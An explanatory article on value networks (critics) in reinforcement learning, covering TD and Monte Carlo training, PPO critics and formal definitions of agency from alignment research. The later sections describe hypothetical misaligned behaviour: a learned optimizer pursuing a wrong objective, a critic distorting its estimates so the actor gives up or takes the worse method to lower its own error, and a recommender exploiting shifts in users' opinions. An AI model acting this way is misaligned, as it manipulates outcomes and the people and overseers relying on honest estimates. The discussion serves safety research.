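# Whether value networks trained on prediction stay non-agentic

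## What is a value network, and how is it trained?

A value network, or critic, is a neural network that estimates how much reward a reinforcement-learning system will collect from its current situation onward. Designers train it only to make accurate estimates, so it seems to be a forecaster with no aims of its own. That description is less clearly right when the critic is very large, when its estimates affect the outcomes it predicts, or when it reasons before giving an estimate.

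Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error from a numerical signal. Time runs in steps. At each step the system is in some *state* (a board position, say, or the text of an unfinished answer) and takes an *action*. The environment returns a number, the *reward*, and a new state. A *policy*, written $\pi$, gives the probability of each action in each state, and the part of the system that holds the policy and picks the actions is the *actor*. The actor's training aims at the *return*, which is the total reward from a given moment on:

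$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

The *discount* $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 10 that arrives on the third step from now adds 8.1 to the return. With $\gamma = 1$ it adds the full 10, and with $\gamma = 0$ only the next reward counts. The return also has a recursive form, $G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma G_{t+1}$, which is the next reward plus the discounted return from the next step.

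Nobody knows the return until the episode (one game, one attempt at a task) is over, and it depends on luck as well as on what the actor does. A critic estimates its average. There are two versions of that average, one for states and one for actions:

$$V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[G_t \mid S_t = s], \qquad Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[G_t \mid S_t = s, A_t = a]$$

$V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return if the actor starts in state $s$ and follows the policy $\pi$. $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return if the actor first takes action $a$ in state $s$, regardless of $\pi$, and follows $\pi$ after that. The difference $Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$ is the *advantage* of the action. As Murphy points out in the overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), advantages average to zero over actions drawn from the policy, so they measure how much better or worse an action is than what the actor would typically do.

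Value and reward can differ greatly. A chess player who has just given up a queen to force mate has received no reward yet, but the position is worth nearly as much as a certain win. It is worth that much only if the player sees the mate, which is why the superscript $\pi$ matters. Value depends on both the state and the policy followed from it, so the correct estimate changes when the policy does.

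In many current applications, the reward is 1 for success at the end and 0 otherwise, with no discounting. The value of a state is then the probability that the current actor will succeed from there. *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses household tasks of this kind in a text environment called ALFWorld, where the agent has 40 steps to finish. An agent told to clean a plate and put it in a cabinet may put it away unwashed. The reward reflects the failure only at the end, but an accurate critic's estimate would fall at the step where the agent made the mistake.

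### Two ways to train the estimate

The direct method is outcome regression, which textbooks call Monte Carlo value learning. The system plays the episode to its end, computes the return that actually followed each state, and moves the estimate for that state a fraction of the way toward it:

$$V(S_t) \leftarrow V(S_t) + \alpha\,[G_t - V(S_t)]$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size. The equivalent for a neural network is to use gradient descent to reduce the squared difference between estimate and return. *TPPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives this loss for a critic trained on a language model's solutions to mathematics problems. The state is the problem plus the solution so far, and the action is the next token (a word or piece of a word). The loss averages $(V_\phi(s_t) - G_t)^2$ over every token of every solution in a batch, where $\phi$ denotes the critic's weights. Since the only reward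 comes at the end, every token in a solution has the same target, 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

A sound first line gets the target 0 if the solution later goes wrong, but similar first lines also appear in solutions that succeed. The prediction with the smallest average squared error against a mixture of zeros and ones is their mean, which here is the probability of success. *Start Classifying* (2026) makes this point in defense of squared error, arguing that all-or-nothing outcomes do not make the method invalid and that the practical problems are in optimization and calibration. In long texts almost no prefix recurs exactly, so the critic can reach the right mean only by generalizing across similar prefixes.

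Temporal-difference (TD) learning does not wait for the outcome. It uses the recursive form of the return and puts the critic's own next estimate in place of the part that has not happened yet:

$$V(S_t) \leftarrow V(S_t) + \alpha\,[R_{t+1} + \gamma V(S_{t+1}) - V(S_t)]$$

The quantity in brackets is the *TD error*. *Temporal-Difference Networks* (Sutton and Tanner, 2004) describes the idea as "learning a guess from a guess".

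Suppose state A always leads to state B with no reward, and leaving B gives a reward of 1. The discount is 1 and the step size is 0.1. If the critic starts with the correct value for B, $V(B) = 1$, and with $V(A) = 0$, then moving from A to B gives a target for A of $0 + 1 = 1$ and a TD error of 1. The update raises $V(A)$ to 0.1 and leaves $V(B)$ unchanged. Later passes raise $V(A)$ to 0.19, then 0.271, and so on toward 1. If both values start at zero instead, the first episode raises only $V(B)$, to 0.1, because $V(B)$ is still zero when it is used as the target for A. $V(A)$ then rises to 0.01 in the second episode. Outcome regression would raise both estimates to 0.1 in the first episode.

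Sutton and Barto's textbook chapter *Temporal-Difference Learning* compares the two rules on a drive home from work. The driver leaves the office expecting a 30-minute trip and gets home after 43. At the highway exit, 20 minutes in, the driver expected 15 minutes more, but the rest of the trip took 23. With a step size of one half, outcome regression raises the estimate for the exit by 4 minutes, but only once the driver is home. TD learning can update the estimate ten minutes after the exit, when the driver is stuck behind a truck and expects another 10 minutes. The target for the exit is then 20 minutes, so its estimate rises by 2.5. Over the whole trip, the driver's forecast of the total time shifts by +10, −5, +5 and +3 minutes. These shifts are the TD errors, and they add up to the 13-minute error in the first estimate. In general, the outcome error at any point is the discounted sum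 of the TD errors from there to the end of the episode, as long as the estimates stay fixed during the episode.

In a table of values, changing the entry for A cannot disturb the entry for B. In a network the two estimates share weights, so the update needs more care. Wang, Blaser and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Can Learn Temporal Difference Methods for In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, give the standard form, with $w$ for the weights and $\hat v$ for the network's estimate:

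$$w \leftarrow w + \alpha\,\big(R_{t+1} + \gamma \hat v(S_{t+1}; w) - \hat v(S_t; w)\big)\,\nabla \hat v(S_t; w)$$

The gradient is taken only through the earlier estimate. The update treats the later estimate as a fixed number, even though it depends on the same weights, which is why the method is called *semi-gradient*. (A variant, the residual gradient, also differentiates the later estimate.) Training on A may still change $V(B)$ a little if the network represents the two states similarly, but no term in the update pushes $V(B)$ toward $V(A)$.

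With limited data, outcome regression and TD learning can give different estimates. Suppose there are eight episodes. Seven begin in B, and six of these end with a reward of 1 and one with 0. The eighth begins in A, moves to B without reward, and ends with 0. Both methods estimate $V(B)$ as 0.75, the average over eight visits. Outcome regression gives $V(A) = 0$, because the only episode that visited A ended with 0. TD learning run to convergence on the same data gives $V(A) = 0.75$, because A always led to B. The estimate of 0 fits the data for A exactly, but 0.75 is the better forecast for the next episode that begins in A, provided that B is the same situation however the system reached it.

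This is the main reason TD learning tends to need less experience, and the saving does not depend on reward. Sutton and Barto treat TD learning as a general prediction method, and Sutton and Tanner used it to forecast a plain observation in a random walk over seven states. After 50 steps of experience, the typical error for forecasts 25 steps ahead was 0.129 with TD learning and 0.297 with regression on outcomes. Both rules penalize overestimates and underestimates alike, and neither contains a term for getting more reward.

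### The value of this policy or of the best one

Everything so far concerns *policy evaluation*, the task of estimating how well a particular policy does. There is a second quantity that also goes by the name of value, and its training target is different in kind. The two satisfy these equations, in which $R(s,a)$ is the reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$ and $s'$ is the state that comes next:

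$$V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}\big[R(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\,V^\pi(s')\big]$$

$$V^*(s) = \max_a \big[R(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\,V^*(s')\big]$$

The first line averages over the actions the actor would take, while the second takes the maximum over every available action and so defines the value of the best possible policy. *Reinforcement Learning* classifies the second problem as *policy optimization*. The best-known method for it, Q-learning, is a TD update whose target is $R_{t+1} + \gamma \max_a Q(S_{t+1}, a)$.

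A standard teaching example shows the difference. An agent crosses a grid beside a cliff. It loses 1 point per step and 100 points for a fall, and one time in ten it moves at random. Q-learning learns values that are accurate for an agent that never moves at random, and the best path for that agent runs along the edge. The real agent follows this path and sometimes falls because of a random move. A TD method that evaluates the agent's actual policy, including the random moves, gives the edge a low value, so the agent takes a longer, safer route and earns more points during training.

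Taking the maximum has two other consequences. First, it tends to produce overestimates, because the estimates are noisy and the largest of several noisy numbers tends to be too large. If ten actions are all worth exactly zero and their estimates scatter around zero, the maximum will almost certainly be positive. Second, a network that estimates $Q^*$ makes a separate actor unnecessary, because the system can take the action with the highest estimate. In an actor-critic system, by contrast, the critic evaluates the current policy, the actor changes it, and the critic must then be trained to evaluate the new policy.

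### Critics, reward models and world models

In modern systems, critics are closely related to reward models, which score what has happened. In language-model training, a reward model usually reads a prompt and a finished response and gives a single number for quality, which it has learned to do from human preferences. Besta, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models*, distinguish the two by what changes during training. Engineers freeze the reward model so that the actor has a fixed target. They keep training the critic, which reads an unfinished response and forecasts the score the current actor will end up with, because each update to the actor changes the correct forecast. Process reward models also score intermediate steps, so their outputs can look much like a critic's, but unlike a critic's forecasts, their scores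 become part of what the actor's training maximizes.

A world model predicts what happens next but doesn't evaluate whether it is good. Gao and colleagues give examples of the difference. Opening a cabinet may produce a long list of irrelevant objects, which a world model has to predict even though they don't affect the chance of success. Heating a mug may produce only a one-line confirmation, yet satisfy the condition on which the whole task depends.

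Their experiment on ALFWorld combined the two networks. At each step the actor proposed four actions, a world model predicted the observation each would produce, and the critic estimated the value of each predicted situation. The agent solved 66.4% of 274 test games when it took the action with the highest estimate, and 56.9% when it took the actor's most frequent proposal. Using real next observations instead of predicted ones raised the first figure to 70.4%. The critic had the same weights as in ordinary training, where it chose no actions. Its estimates controlled the agent's behavior here because a selection rule outside the network used them to choose actions.

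DreamerV3, the system in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), has separate networks for its world model, actor and critic. The world model generates imagined sequences 16 steps long. The actor learns to raise the return within these sequences, and the critic estimates the returns to expect under the current actor, including rewards beyond the sixteenth step.

### Where critics are in use

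Game playing is the oldest application. In the early 1990s, Gerald Tesauro at IBM used TD learning to train a backgammon program, TD-Gammon, on games against itself. After 1.5 million games, it played just below the level of the best humans. The robotics textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) presents Monte Carlo and TD learning as the two foundational approaches to reinforcement learning.

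Language-model training has used value networks less consistently. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), for years the usual algorithm, trains a critic alongside the actor. In the simplest setting, it credits each token with the final reward minus the critic's estimate at that point. If the critic estimated a 0.8 chance of success, the token gets +0.2 when the answer is right and −0.8 when it is wrong. The estimate is a *baseline*, a number that training subtracts from the return to reduce noise. *Bringing Value Models Back* (Shan, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) stresses that subtracting the baseline does not change the actor's objective on average. Even a poor critic therefore need not give the actor the wrong goal.

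Even a poor critic takes a lot of computation, because it is typically a language model itself. According to Besta and colleagues, it doubles the computation for training. Many developers therefore moved to methods without a critic. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) samples several answers to the same prompt and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. A similar method called RLOO compares it with the average of the other answers. These methods take less computation, but they give every token in an answer the same credit, including the correct steps that came before an error.

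Researchers in 2026 are trying to bring critics back, starting by measuring how badly existing ones predict. Wang and colleagues estimated true success probabilities by sampling many continuations from points along a solution, then checked whether the critic's estimate moved in the same direction between those points. It did 50.34% of the time early in training and 45.91% at the end, no better than chance. In one solution, a false claim cut the true chance of success by 0.992 while the critic's estimate rose by 0.036. The team changed the critic to add up a contribution from each token on a log-odds scale, because changes in a success probability should add on that scale under Bayes' rule. Average mathematics scores were 7.0 and 8.4 points higher than with PPO for two sizes of actor. In a separate test with the actor held fixed, the new critic got the direction right only 52.71% of the time,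 against 50.70% for a standard critic with the same loss. Either very small improvements in prediction add up over thousands of tokens, or part of the gain in scores has another source.

Other repairs change the form of the critic's output. *Start Classifying* replaces the single number with a probability distribution over possible values and takes its mean. This raised the average score on five sets of competition problems from 15.88 to 18.74. Shan and colleagues have the critic write out its reasoning before it gives a number. Gao and colleagues instead keep the ordinary critic and apply it to imagined next steps during training, which raised success on ALFWorld from 63.5% to 87.5%.

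Some of their measurements are more favorable to an ordinary critic. It correctly ranked 57% of 195 pairs of alternative actions whose estimated chances of success differed. When one action had led to success in all three trial continuations and the other in none, it ranked 11 of 12 pairs correctly.

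## What would make a value network an agent rather than a predictor?

Calling a value network an agent can mean at least three things. The network may run a search or a learning process internally while it computes an estimate. It may have an objective other than accuracy. Or it may select its estimates for their effects on the world. These are easy to confuse because they usually occur together in people, but any one can be true of a value network without the other two. Existing value networks often forecast badly, but that alone does not make them agents.

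### Three claims that can come apart

Suppose a critic's input includes a record of the last hundred episodes, and the network has learned to fit a straight line to that record before estimating the current state's value. To fit the line, it searches for the slope and intercept with the smallest squared error, so the network is running a small learning process. Its objective is still accuracy, and the calculation doesn't depend on what anyone will do with the estimate.

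Engineers have also built critics that search by design. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk et al., 2019) cites TreeQN, a Q-learning system whose network searches a tree of imagined future states to compute the value of each action. This search has an objective besides accuracy, since it ranks imagined moves by the reward they lead to, but that objective applies only to the imagined moves. The network outputs an estimate of what the best line of play is worth, and it does not raise or lower that estimate to influence whoever reads it.

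A critic can have an objective other than accuracy without doing any search. Suppose engineers want a cautious critic, so they fill a lookup table using a loss that counts squared overestimates nine times as heavily as squared underestimates. If the actor succeeds from a given state half the time, the estimate with the lowest average loss is 0.1, although the accurate one is 0.5. Every entry sacrifices accuracy for caution. Yet using the table only means reading off a stored number, and the loss didn't take into account what effects the numbers would have.

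Finally, suppose an actor attempts a task only if the critic's estimate is above 0.5 and otherwise gives up. When it makes an attempt, it succeeds 60% of the time. An estimate of 0.6 is then right on average, but every attempt ends in 1 or 0, so the average squared error is 0.24. An estimate of 0 makes the actor give up. The return is then exactly 0, and so is the error. A critic that gives the estimate 0 for this reason selects its output for its effect, even though accuracy is its only objective. It needs no internal search either, because an engineer could try both estimates many times and store the one with the smaller error in a table. (Whether ordinary training pushes a critic in this direction is a separate question, and the answer depends on the details of the update.)

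The table in the last example would keep the same number if the actor's threshold changed, because the engineer did all the selecting when filling it in. Whether the table selects outputs for their effects therefore depends on whether we consider the finished table alone or together with the process that produced it. One well-known definition in the literature covers only the finished network, while another often has to include its training.

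### Looking inside the network

Hubinger and colleagues call a system an *optimizer* if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or policies for those that score high on an objective it represents explicitly. The definition depends on the system's internal structure, not its behavior. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle very well, but it isn't an optimizer, because it runs no search; its designer did the searching. Hubinger and colleagues distinguish a system's purpose, which is what someone optimized it to do, from its goal, which is what it optimizes for, if anything.

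Gradient descent is an optimizer because it searches through possible weights for a network. If the network it finds is also an optimizer, the paper calls that network a *mesa-optimizer*, or learned optimizer. There are then two objectives, one for training and one for the network's own search, and *inner alignment* is the problem of making them match. An actor is usually trained to maximize expected return, while a critic is trained to minimize prediction error. A critic that searched internally for the estimate with the smallest expected error would therefore be a learned optimizer with exactly the objective its designers intended.

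A mismatch can arise when two objectives agree throughout training. In the paper's example, an agent trained to find doors in mazes where every door is red may learn to reach either doors or red things. In a maze with blue doors and red furniture, it may then navigate competently to the furniture. A critic trained in the same mazes could similarly give high estimates near anything red. On this definition, the critic has a wrong objective if it searches for the estimate that best matches closeness to red things. If it has only learned a correlation between red and reward, it has no objective, and the high estimate near the furniture is an ordinary forecasting error.

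Observing outputs may not settle which of these is the case, because for any system, one can construct an objective that its behavior maximizes. A bottle cap, for example, maximizes the objective of behaving like a bottle cap. The definition therefore requires examining the algorithm, which is hard to do for a large network.

The definition also assumes that search gives a system enough structure to have a coherent objective. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge this assumption and regard it as unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient. A large critic might pursue an objective through many learned rules of thumb, with no identifiable search, and the definition would not count it as an optimizer. It would count TreeQN as one even if TreeQN's estimates were only written to a log file and never used to control a robot. The definition suits the claim about internal search, but it covers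 objectives only in systems that search, and it does not cover effects on the world. It also leaves open how likely training is to produce a large critic with a wrong objective, which needs a separate argument.

### Asking what would change

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents, roughly, as systems that would adopt a different policy if their actions had different effects on the world. The definition does not require any particular algorithm inside the system. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would not grow if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets its price to maximize profit is an agent, because it would change the price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to it.

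Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The cheese is in the right-hand square with probability 0.9 and otherwise in the left-hand one. The floor is icy, and one time in four the mouse slips and ends up on the side it was trying to avoid. Going right therefore finds the cheese 70% of the time, and going left 30%. If the ice gets so bad that the mouse slips three times in four, going left becomes the better choice because it now finds the cheese 70% of the time. A mouse that has had time to learn about the new ice will switch.

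To turn this into a procedure, Kenton and colleagues distinguish the variables in a situation from the *mechanisms* that determine them. The mouse's final position is a variable, and the slipperiness of the ice is part of the mechanism that determines it. The mouse's policy is also a mechanism. An experimenter changes one mechanism at a time, holds the others fixed, and checks which mechanisms change in response. If the mouse's policy changes when the ice is made more or less slippery, the mouse may be an agent.

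A further check separates ends from means. If the mouse's position stopped affecting whether it got the cheese, its policy would stop responding to the ice, so position is only a means. The policy would still respond to where the cheese is placed even if getting the cheese had no further consequences, so getting the cheese is the mouse's utility. Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure labels every decision and utility correctly under five assumptions. The strongest are that every agent plays a best response after every change and that separate agents do not share a utility.

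A finished device often fails this test. If someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room, the old thermostat will still switch it on when the room is cold, so the thermostat is not an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewired heater, so the thermostat together with its design process passes. Kenton and colleagues treat learned policies the same way. Once training ends, the weights stay fixed, and the policy behaves as before even if its actions start to have different effects. Retraining in the changed environment would produce a different policy, so the policy together with its training process is an agent.

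The same reasoning applies to critics. If an engineer changes a system to take the action with the lowest estimate instead of the highest, a frozen critic still gives the same estimates in the same situations, but a critic that is still in training learns from the new outcomes, and its estimates shift. Likewise, the lookup table that held an estimate of 0 to make the actor give up is not an agent by itself, but the table combined with the trial and error that filled it is an agent.

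However, some frozen networks do adapt. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues argue in *Agency from a causal perspective* that adaptation comes in degrees. A species adapts to cold by evolving thicker fur over many generations, while a person who notices the cold puts on a coat. Language models can learn some things from the prompt without any change to their weights. A frozen critic that read a history of its own estimates and their consequences might do the same, and would pass the test without retraining. MacDermott and colleagues also treat influence as a separate dimension of agency. A language model has much more influence when millions of people use it than when only its developers do, whether or not it adapts to the consequences.

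The definition may be hard to apply to real systems. Commenting on the forum post *Discovering Agents* (zac_kenton, 2022), Ryan Carey objected that one must first decide what counts as a policy and what counts as a representation of influence on the world. He doubted that questions such as whether a spinal reflex is a policy have right or wrong answers, and thought the definition mainly shows how hard it is to identify agents. Tom Everitt, a coauthor of the paper, replied that a reflex inherits its agency from evolution, much as a thermostat inherits its agency from its designers, whereas "proper agents" are agentic in themselves. Carey's objection is weaker for value networks than for reflexes, because engineers know which parameters make up the network and which process sets them.

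### A critic and an actor in one step

Kenton and colleagues apply their procedure to about the smallest possible actor-critic system. The critic produces a list $Q$, with one estimate for each available action. The actor takes an action $A$, which leads to a state $S$, which determines a reward $R$, and the episode ends. The estimate for the action taken is $Y = Q(A)$. The two parts have different utilities:

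$$\text{critic: } W = -(R - Y)^2 \qquad\qquad \text{actor: } Y = Q(A)$$

The critic and the actor each have a utility that differs from the reward. The critic's is highest when its estimate for the action taken is as close as possible to the reward. The actor's is highest when it takes the action with the highest estimate, whether or not that estimate is right.

Suppose the actor has to answer a mathematics problem and can use a quick method, which is right 30% of the time, or a careful one, which is right 60% of the time. The state is whether the answer is right, and the grader gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. An accurate critic estimates the value of the quick method at 0.3 and the careful method at 0.6, so the actor uses the careful method. The table shows what happens when one mechanism changes.

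| Change | Accurate estimates (quick, careful) | Actor's choice with the old estimates | Actor's choice with the new estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3, 0.6 | careful | careful |
| The methods' success rates swap | 0.6, 0.3 | careful | quick |
| The grader rewards wrong answers instead | 0.7, 0.4 | careful | quick |

The critic responds directly to how actions lead to states and how states lead to rewards. The actor changes its choice only after the critic has changed its estimates.

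Cutting connections between variables shows what each part optimizes. If the reward no longer depended on the state, the critic would stop responding to how actions lead to states, so it uses the state only to forecast reward. Its response to the accuracy score doesn't depend on any further effect of that score. The procedure therefore identifies two agents, a critic whose utility is accuracy and an actor whose utility is the critic's estimate.

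A critic in training thus passes the causal test even if it is an ordinary predictor. In this model, the procedure identifies accuracy as the critic's utility, so passing the test does not imply any other objective. Passing also does not imply that the estimates manipulate anything outside the score, because the critic's policy responds only to an estimate's effect on the score.

This result depends on which variables the modeler includes. Kenton and colleagues point out that if a diagram leaves out a utility, the variables that feed into it will look like utilities. The accuracy score depends on the reward and the estimate, so if a modeler left out the score, the procedure would label the reward as something the critic pursues, even though the critic would be the same.

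### Christiano's puzzle

An earlier result appeared to give a simple way to find out what a system has reason to influence. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) define an *instrumental control incentive* for a single decision. An agent has this incentive on a variable if the decision can affect the agent's utility through that variable. They prove that a causal diagram allows such an incentive exactly when a path of arrows runs from the decision, through the variable, to the utility. An optimal policy may regularly change a variable as a side effect, but the agent has no incentive to change it if no path leads from that variable to the utility.

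The rule gives sensible answers in simple cases. A program that predicts applicants' university grades, and whose utility is accuracy, has no incentive to change the grades, because in the diagram its prediction affects only the accuracy score. A recommender system that maximizes clicks does have an incentive to influence users' opinions, because the posts it shows affect those opinions, and the opinions affect clicks.

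In 2019, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano privately questioned whether the method was reliable. Actor-critic systems get reward by bringing about states that lead to it, but the method can wrongly imply that they have no incentive to do so. This happens with an apparently reasonable diagram that treats the critic's estimates as the only decision and the actor as a mechanism. In this diagram, the action affects the state, the state affects the reward, and both the reward and the estimates affect the critic's accuracy score. No arrow runs from the estimates to the state or the reward, so under the rule the system has no incentive to influence either of them.

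The diagram omits the actor's dependence on the critic. The critic's estimates shape the policy by which the actor chooses, but they do not directly affect the action within the model's single episode. The influence therefore runs from one mechanism to another, and an ordinary diagram shows only arrows between variables. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the single-agent diagram is a mistake. Their procedure finds two decisions with two utilities, and the rule in *Agent Incentives* does not apply to two agents. They argue that the field would need a notion of incentive for several agents that captures the influence actor and critic exert jointly.

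A dependence between mechanisms can undermine a safety argument in other systems too. To remove a recommender's incentive to manipulate opinions, Everitt and colleagues proposed having it maximize the clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user. They added that the model must predict what the original user would click, without building in the effects of earlier posts. Kenton and colleagues show that if this condition fails, as it may when engineers simply fit the model to past click data, a change in how people react to recommendations changes the model's predictions, which then change the recommender's policy. The recommender adapts to how its posts shift opinions, even though the diagram shows no such incentive. The predictor can be accurate and harmless by itself and still pass on the information that lets another component exploit people's reactions.

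### When two parts make one agent

Kenton and colleagues also drew a coarser diagram of the actor-critic system. It leaves out the estimates and shows one agent whose action leads to a state and then to a reward, which is its utility. Applied to this diagram, the rule correctly identifies an incentive to influence both state and reward. A reader commenting on *Discovering Agents* argues for something similar, treating the critic as part of the mechanism behind the action rather than as a separate agent. But if both diagrams describe the same system, it is not obvious what justifies using the coarser one. Kenton and colleagues called it accurate but gave no general reason.

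*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) supplies the missing argument using *causal abstraction*, a theory of when a simple model is faithful to a detailed one. The basic requirement is that experiments on the two models agree. If we change the detailed model, work out the result and translate it into the simple model's terms, we must get the same answer as if we had translated the change first and worked out its result in the simple model. This must hold for every change that has a translation. The abstraction is *strong* if every possible change to a mechanism in the simple model also corresponds to some change in the detailed one.

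In the simple model, a part is an agent with a given utility if it responds rationally to that utility in every situation. In most of the paper, "rational" means playing a best response. This definition admits trivial cases, because any behavior is a best response if the utility is constant. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore call an agent *non-trivial* only if its behavior differs between at least two settings of the other mechanisms.

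Their Proposition 17 concerns the one-step system with two actions and two states. Let $s_a$ be the probability that action $a$ leads to state 1, and let $r_0$ and $r_1$ be the probabilities of a reward in states 0 and 1. The critic's estimate for each action is

$$Q(a) = (1 - s_a)\,r_0 + s_a\,r_1$$

The actor compares $Q(0)$ with $Q(1)$ and takes the action with the higher value. The right-hand side of the equation is the expected reward for action $a$, so an agent with no critic that maximized expected reward would make the same choice as the actor for all values of $s_0$, $s_1$, $r_0$ and $r_1$. The one-agent model is therefore a strong abstraction of the actor-critic pair, and in it the agent's utility is the reward.

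In the worked example with two methods, the critic's estimates changed when the grader began to reward wrong answers, and the actor switched to the method that produced more wrong answers. Together they followed the reward, although the critic only made forecasts and the actor only followed them.

This resolves the puzzle, but it also means we can infer little about a system from the fact that its critic has no aims of its own. The pair in Proposition 17 maximizes reward precisely because its critic is accurate and has no such aims. The household agent described earlier, which took whichever proposed action had the highest estimate, is a similar case in practice.

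### Ruling agency out

Jørgensen and colleagues also have a result in the opposite direction. By Proposition 16, a component of the simple model cannot be a non-trivial agent if three conditions hold:

- The simple model is a strong abstraction of the detailed one.
- The mechanisms of all the low-level parts that make up the component are independent, meaning that they stay the same whatever happens to the other mechanisms.
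- The translation of the component's inputs loses no information, so that two different low-level inputs never become the same high-level input.

The proof takes any two situations in the simple model. Because the abstraction is strong, changes to the detailed model can produce each one. The low-level parts have fixed mechanisms, so they respond to their inputs in the same way in both situations. A translation that loses nothing preserves this sameness in the simple model, so the component's behavior is also the same in both.

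Without the condition on inputs, a fixed rule can appear to adapt. Suppose a man always takes an umbrella under dark clouds and never under light ones, but a coarse model records only that it is cloudy. In a month when dark clouds appear on half of the cloudy days, he takes the umbrella on half of those days. In a month when all the clouds are dark, he takes it on every cloudy day. In the coarse model, his policy seems to have changed between the two months, even though he followed the same rule in both.

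For value networks, the condition on mechanisms matters most. A frozen critic combined with a frozen selection rule satisfies it, so if the other two conditions hold, the combination is at most a trivial agent. An actor that adjusts its policy to a changing critic does not satisfy it, so the proposition does not apply. Such an actor may still not be an agent, because the conditions are sufficient for ruling out agency but may not be necessary. Jørgensen and colleagues offer the result as a first example of a theory that is still largely missing.

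### What the one-step model assumes

The models describe equilibria, where every part has finished adapting to the others. Jørgensen and colleagues note that this leaves out learning dynamics, and that agents learning at the same time can cycle without ever converging. The one-step setting also removes much of what makes value estimation difficult, because there are no later decisions to forecast and, unlike in TD learning, no estimates are trained on other estimates. The models also assume a perfect critic, but the PPO critics described earlier are far from perfect. An actor that follows a critic with systematic errors maximizes the flawed estimates, so the pair may no longer fit the description of a reward maximizer.

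Modelling a group as a single agent can be informative even when the fit is imperfect. Jørgensen and colleagues simulated five countries, with 1,000 citizens in total, who voted on pollution levels. They then tested how well a model with one agent per country predicted the results after the citizens' preferences changed. When each country followed its median voter, the model's error was 88.6% lower than that of a baseline that always predicted the original levels. When a randomly chosen citizen decided for each country, the model's error was 9.3% higher than the baseline's. A similar test could in principle measure how closely a real actor and critic resemble one agent, though the paper does not attempt this.

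Collective agency also depends on what kind of rationality the parts have. Suppose two agents with the same utility each choose 0 or 1. They get a payoff of 1 if both choose 0, 2 if both choose 1, and nothing if they differ. Both choosing 0 is an equilibrium, because neither gains by switching alone, but a single agent controlling both choices would choose 1 for both. So under best responses, these two agents do not form a collective agent even though their goals are identical, whereas the actor and critic do form one with different goals. Jørgensen and colleagues show that the two agents would form one under *first-mover* rationality, where each chooses assuming that the other will respond.

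In the actor-critic case too, the actor and critic can each respond optimally to the other and still settle on the worse action. The critic's utility depends only on its estimate for the action the actor takes. In the example with two methods, suppose the critic correctly estimates 0.3 for the quick method but gives the careful one 0.2, which is far too low. The actor then uses the quick method, and the critic's error about the careful method doesn't reduce its utility, because the actor never tries that method. Neither can do better by changing alone, yet the pair earns 0.3 on average when it could earn 0.6. Proposition 17 avoids this because its model specifies a critic that is accurate about both actions, including the one not taken, which in practice requires exploration.

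A critic with first-mover rationality accounts for how the actor will respond to its estimates. It could lower its own error by understating the value of the careful method, so that the actor uses the quick method even though the careful one is better. The quick method's reward has a variance of 0.21, against 0.24 for the careful method, so the critic's average squared error is smaller with the quick method. A critic that plays a best response treats the actor's policy as fixed, so understating the value would not lower its error. The one-step model excludes first-mover behavior by assumption.

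## Can a value estimate bring about the outcome it predicts?

An estimate affects an outcome only if some part of the system uses it, and an error matters much more in some uses than in others. The actor's objective stays the same if training only subtracts the estimate from the return. But an estimate that determines which action the system takes, or whether the system keeps trying, can help produce the outcome it predicts.

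### The estimate as a baseline

Policy-gradient methods train an actor by making actions more likely when they lead to high returns. Let $\theta$ be the actor's weights and $b(s)$ the baseline, which is usually the critic's estimate. The update averages this quantity over many sampled actions:

$$\big(G_t - b(s_t)\big)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

The gradient is the change in weights that makes action $a_t$ more likely. The bracket sets the size of the step, and its sign determines whether the action becomes more or less likely.

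Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, prove that the baseline has no effect on the average, as long as it does not depend on the action just taken. Its contribution in state $s$ is

$$\sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\, b(s)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = b(s) \sum_a \nabla_\theta\, \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = b(s)\, \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

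The action probabilities add up to 1 whatever the weights are, so no change in the weights can raise them all. A number $b$ that is the same for every action therefore cancels out. If $b$ depended on the action, it could not be factored out of the sum.

Suppose an actor uses a careful method with probability 0.6 and a quick one with probability 0.4, and a single weight controls the choice. The gradient is 0.4 for the careful method and −0.6 for the quick one. The careful method always earns 1 and the quick one 0. With no baseline, the average update is $0.6 \times 1 \times 0.4 = 0.24$. With a baseline of 0.5, it is $0.6 \times 0.5 \times 0.4 + 0.4 \times (-0.5) \times (-0.6)$, which is also 0.24. Even a baseline of 10, far above either reward, gives $-2.16 + 2.40 = 0.24$.

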